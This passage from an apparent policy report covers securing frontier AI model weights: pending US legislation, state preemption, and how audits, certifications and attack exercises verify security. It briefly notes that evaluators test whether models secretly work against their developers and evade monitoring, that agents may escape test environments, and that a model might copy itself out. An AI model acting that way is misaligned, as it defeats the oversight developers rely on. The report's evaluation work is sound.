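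Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have NIST write standards for dangerous AI systems and would require independent audits before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents that escape from test environments among the risks, but not the theft of weights. An audit timed to a model's release could also come too late to prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training ends.

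The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that isn't legally enforceable. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine weight security if the company agreed, but without a common standard, two auditors might reach opposite conclusions about the same data center.

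| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Great American AI Act | Never introduced as one bill; its authors split it into several |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Apparently stalled; the defense act covers much of its purpose |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| Cantwell's framework | An outline without bill text |
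| White House accord | Signed and voluntary |

### Would federal law override the states?

The Great American AI Act would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. A state law limiting access to unreleased weights would almost certainly have fallen within that ban. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They predicted that companies would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down.

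The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A state rule that required two-person approval for weight transfers isn't obviously about transparency, auditing or reporting, so it might survive. States could then still require specific security measures even though they could no longer make developers describe their security, which Congress may not have intended.

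On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. This "floor preemption" suits a security baseline because states could demand more than the federal minimum. But someone would have to decide which laws are weaker. A state law that required developers to report stolen weights within 24 hours but didn't cover tampering would be stricter than the federal law on theft and weaker on tampering.

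The bill may also lose its Republican author over the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

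Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto from a president who has opposed binding AI rules, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House, assuming every Democrat voted in favor. Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that protecting weights from China is one of the few AI measures that might attract such majorities. He also mentions attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass, which is how Section 1513 became law.

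### Objections to a federal mandate

Industry groups object most often to the cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of guarding weights at a handful of companies.

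That cost could still be high, particularly for defense against nation-states. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS, proposes a small secure facility for running finished models, to find out what advanced security costs and whether it is feasible. Such a test would be a good idea before Congress required SL4 or SL5, but an SL3 requirement doesn't need to wait for it because SL3 relies mostly on familiar measures.

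Developers also argue that they already have every reason to protect their most valuable property. Much like Nevo, Mitch and colleagues answer that competition discourages spending on security. A rule that binds every developer would ease that pressure.

A mandate might be hardest on small firms, since a company with 50 employees can't easily staff a security center around the clock. Most of the proposals address this with thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has lighter duties for smaller developers. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer of very large models if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that falls below the states' revenue threshold.

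Security work can slow down research, and Mitch and colleagues note that this could help competitors in China that don't face the same rules. A stolen model would probably help those competitors more than a few weeks' delay would. The rules may also go out of date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, said of a proposed three-year block on state laws that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His remark also applies to a federal list of controls. Letting an agency update the list would help only if the agency did so, and the chemical program's neglected guidance shows that it may not.

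The most serious doubt is whether the agency would have enough expertise. A regulator that can't tell a hardware limit on outgoing data from a software one might demand expensive paperwork and miss the flaw that matters. Developers can pay security engineers far more than the government can. Licensed private auditors would ease the shortage, but officials would still need to know enough to recognize a bad auditor. Congress could also let the regulator borrow testers from the National Security Agency, which already employs people who know how states break into networks, but the regulator would have to compete with the military for their time.

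## How assessors check security and how well the checks work

A rule that protects model weights is only useful if someone can check whether a developer follows it. Suppose a developer promises that no single employee can copy its weights. An outsider could accept the promise, read the company's documents, test the approval system, send a government inspector, automatically collect data from the company's machines, or hire a team to try to steal a copy. Other industries have tried most of these methods, and the results show some of the ways they can fail.

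### Six ways to check one promise

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who usually pays | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | What the company knows and admits | What it doesn't know or conceals | The company | None for outsiders |
| Private certification (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | Missing policies and neglected procedures | Systems outside the agreed scope | The company | Documents, interviews, sample records |
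| Testing each control | Whether two-person approval actually works | Attacks that no listed control addresses | The company or an agency | Settings, logs and test accounts |
| Government inspection | Problems the company would rather hide | Changes between visits | The government, sometimes through industry fees | Whatever the law allows |
| Automated monitoring | A new weakness within days or hours | Bribery, and machines that aren't connected to it | The company | A constant feed of technical data |
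| Attack exercise | A working route to the weights | Routes the team didn't or couldn't try | The company, or the government for its own teams | Anything from nothing to full network plans |

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an accredited body can certify that a company meets it. Both can involve more than reading documents. The fuller type of SOC 2 report, for example, covers whether controls worked over a period of months. But the company largely decides which systems to include, and neither scheme limits how many people may read a weight file.

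The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those that use independent methods. For weight security, an assessor confirming the company's work might read the report of its last attack exercise and judge whether it supports the company's conclusions, while an independent assessor would run a new exercise. The first approach is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets, but the assessor may miss the same problems that the company's tests missed.

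### Contractors that graded themselves

Self-attestation costs very little, and a company may know its network better than an outside assessor does, but it also has an obvious reason to score itself generously. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 under the contractor standard in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Pentagon assessors scored the company at −170 in 2024. That 280-point gap is wider than the 246-point gap at MORSECORP.

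LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations, with no finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. MORSECORP, by contrast, admitted the main facts of its case.

The government began the LOGZONE case itself, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The MORSECORP case began with a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The False Claims Act therefore gives insiders a strong reason to report a false score. But someone still has to discover that the score is false, which took more than two years in LOGZONE's case.

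ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working* reports nine cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025, worth more than $52 million. Large, experienced contractors have also settled. Wulf, Belk and Tarosky (2026), in *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*, report that Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* describes alleged failures that began in 2015.

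The threat of a lawsuit may make companies more careful about what they claim, but it is a poor substitute for checking the security of model weights early, because a settlement can't undo a theft. The act also covers only claims for government money, so it doesn't apply to developers with no government business.

### Certificates for a website full of flaws

The payment card industry offers an unusually direct test of private certification. Card companies require online shops to pass regular security scans, and each shop picks and pays the company that scans it. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws and hired six scanning services to certify it. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. The other six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which such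 a scanner can't see.

The researchers ordered a scan, fixed only what the service required, and repeated this until they received a certificate. Two of the services used the same scanning system, so they share a row in the table.

| Service | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
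| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

The last two columns don't add up to 29 because some services found flaws without demanding repairs, and one repair sometimes fixed two flaws. Several services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet but still certified the shop, although the industry's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure. None of the six services found either of two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login page. At least five of the six broke the scanning guidelines.

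Price was a poor guide to quality. The two services that shared a scanning system charged $2,995 and $495 a year. The council's approval didn't guarantee quality either, even though a service must first pass a test on a specially prepared website.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran their own, gentler scanner on 1,203 real online shops. They found that 94 percent had at least one violation and 86 percent had one that should have disqualified them.

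The study tested automated scans, not on-site audits, which the card industry generally requires only of merchants with more than a million transactions a year. It therefore provides little evidence about how well a skilled auditor performs on site. But it does show a risk in letting companies choose who certifies them, because a merchant that wants to pass with the least work has a reason to choose Scanner 3, and Scanner 2 may lose customers by being thorough. AI developers that choose their own auditors, as Illinois will allow, would have the same incentive.

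### Narrow audits and slow ones

Companies can't choose a lenient assessor for a government audit, but the audit can still check too little. In 2024, the US health department's inspector general reviewed the department's audits of how health-care organizations and their contractors protect patients' data. The review, *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, found that the auditors had checked only 8 of 180 requirements. None of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards, such as locks or access controls.

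The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it audited 166 health-care organizations and 41 of their contractors. Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches* reports that the office responsible had completed no audits since 2017 and started none in 2022, citing a lack of money. The 207 audits couldn't reveal whether a hospital had left its server room unlocked. An audit program for model weights could miss similar lapses if it tracked how many companies auditors visited but not what they examined.

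FedRAMP's assessments cover far more controls, but authorization can be expensive. For *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO sent questionnaires to 13 cloud providers. The eight that gave a figure estimated that pursuing an authorization had cost between $300,000 and $3.7 million. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because one provider's $367,000 covered only its outside assessor, while another's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its systems.

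Several providers complained of delays. One asked the federal review board about its application and heard nothing for several months. Two said that their assessors didn't always fully understand the FedRAMP process. GAO warns that these answers don't represent all agencies and providers, and FedRAMP has rewritten much of its process since then. Still, a delay of several months would be a serious problem for a frontier developer, which might train a new model and open another data center before it received a decision on the old ones.

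### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

The payment-card study measured whether scanners find flaws, which is easier than measuring whether certificates prevent thefts. Rahaman and colleagues note that the retailer Target was marked as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013. This shows that a compliant company can still lose its data, but a single case can't show whether compliant companies suffer fewer breaches on average.

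Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies could overstate or understate the effect of certification. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, and they might suffer fewer breaches even without one. Certified companies may also be larger, more attractive to thieves and better at noticing break-ins, which would make certification look less effective than it is. Public data on regulated companies' security is also scarce, as Mitch and colleagues found.

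Better data from other industries would help a regulator choose among certificates. It would be less useful for judging protection against states, because most of the attacks in a large sample of shops and hospitals would be by criminals. Breach statistics about frontier developers themselves won't settle the question soon, because there are too few developers and too few publicly known thefts.

### What ten failed attacks prove

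An attack exercise, such as having a hired team try to steal a dummy weight file, directly tests whether security measures work. If the team succeeds even once, the developer knows that a route exists and can close it, but if the team fails, the result is much harder to interpret.

Suppose the attacks in ten exercises all fail. If each attack has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. A developer whose defenses fail in about a quarter of such attacks would therefore survive ten in a row about one time in 20. After ten failed attacks, assessors can't rule out any success rate below 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

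| Exercises in a row that all fail | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Nobody will run 299 serious exercises against one company, and even a 1 percent success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying.

The calculation assumes that every exercise has the same chance of success and that the results are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If the same team returns ten times with the same tools, and those tools can't exploit the one flaw that matters, its ten failures may provide little more evidence than one. Using different teams would help. If the developer rebuilds its network after the fifth exercise, the first five results apply only to the old network.

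The calculation also applies only to attackers like the hired team. The team might have a few weeks and a contract that forbids bribing employees, threatening someone's family or tampering with equipment at a supplier. A foreign intelligence service can do all of these things and wait years for an opportunity. The limit that ten failed attempts put on the hired team's success rate therefore doesn't apply to a state's.

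A developer can make an exercise more informative by giving the team a head start, such as an employee's password or a program already running inside the network. The team then spends its few weeks testing the defenses closest to the weights. The exercise no longer measures how hard it is to gain that initial access, but a state with enough time may gain it anyway.

### Outside assessors at the frontier developers

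Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, they conclude that no reliable mechanism for this exists today.

The outside scrutiny that developers announced in 2026 mostly concerned how models behave, not whether someone could steal them. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks include testing whether a model would secretly work against its developer and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. This work could help with one threat to the weights, a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, but it wouldn't show how many employees can read the weight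 file.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture may do an honest job, but embarrassing findings could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

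Developers also want some control over what evaluators publish. According to RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, though Anthropic says the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information without editing the whole text. It changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, but the researchers said their main conclusions remained.

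Some secrecy about assessment findings is reasonable. A report that an administrator's account can bypass the two-person rule would be very useful to a thief until the developer fixed the problem. But a developer that can veto publication could hide the finding permanently. A fair compromise might let the developer delay publication of the technical details for a fixed period, while the assessor immediately publishes what it tested and whether the developer passed.

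The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers' safety practices and credits Anthropic for its commitments to third-party audits. A commitment to an audit is weaker evidence than an audit result. There appear to be few, if any, published results from tests in which outsiders tried to steal a frontier developer's weights. Developers may have commissioned such tests and kept the results private. Those results would help developers fix their defenses, but customers and lawmakers couldn't use them to judge security.

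### Checks that suit model weights

The Pentagon's program covers tens of thousands of contractors, so it can't examine each one in great depth. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If there were 15, one government team could spend three weeks at each every year and have seven weeks left. The main constraint is finding people skilled enough to do the work.

A team from the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command could also imitate a state attacker much more closely than a private firm could. It might know of software flaws that no company has heard of, and it wouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers wider access to voluntary government penetration tests, even without a mandatory regime. A government team would still have to obey the law and avoid damaging the developer's systems, so a failed attack would be weaker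 evidence than a successful one.

Security clearances would let assessors use classified information about how foreign states operate. But if the developer's engineers lacked clearances, the assessors might find a flaw and be unable to explain how they found it. The government could clear a few engineers at each developer, or the assessors could tell the developer what to fix without revealing the attack method.

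Security assessments also need to protect the developer's secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends shared definitions for levels of access, from using a model to examining its inner workings. To check weight security, assessors usually need network plans, access lists and logs, but not the weights, because a dummy file works just as well for a simulated theft. OpenAI's evaluators, by contrast, may receive model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and each person who can open one is another target for thieves.

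Hardware could supply some evidence between visits. An assessor can install and seal a device that limits outgoing data, measure whether it enforces the limit, and check later that nobody has replaced it. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a fingerprint of its built-in software, could show every day that the machines in the enclave run approved code. These checks are harder to fake than a screenshot and reveal little about the company's research, but they cover only the machines set up for them. A forgotten copy of the weights on a research server would produce no warning, so a person still has to search for such copies.

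Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A yearly audit is therefore a poor fit for a network that changes every week. A regulator could require automated reports on the most important controls and order a new test after any major change, such as a new data center or a rebuilt approval system. It would also need to define "major" narrowly enough to keep testing from becoming constant.

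The regulator could choose the assessors and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. The assessors would still need checking, and according to Altiorem's summary, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. That body could use the method of the payment-card study. With the developer's consent, it could hide a dummy weight file on an ordinary research server, or give a test account more access than the rules allow, and see whether the assessor finds the problem. The assessor should get no warning of the check.
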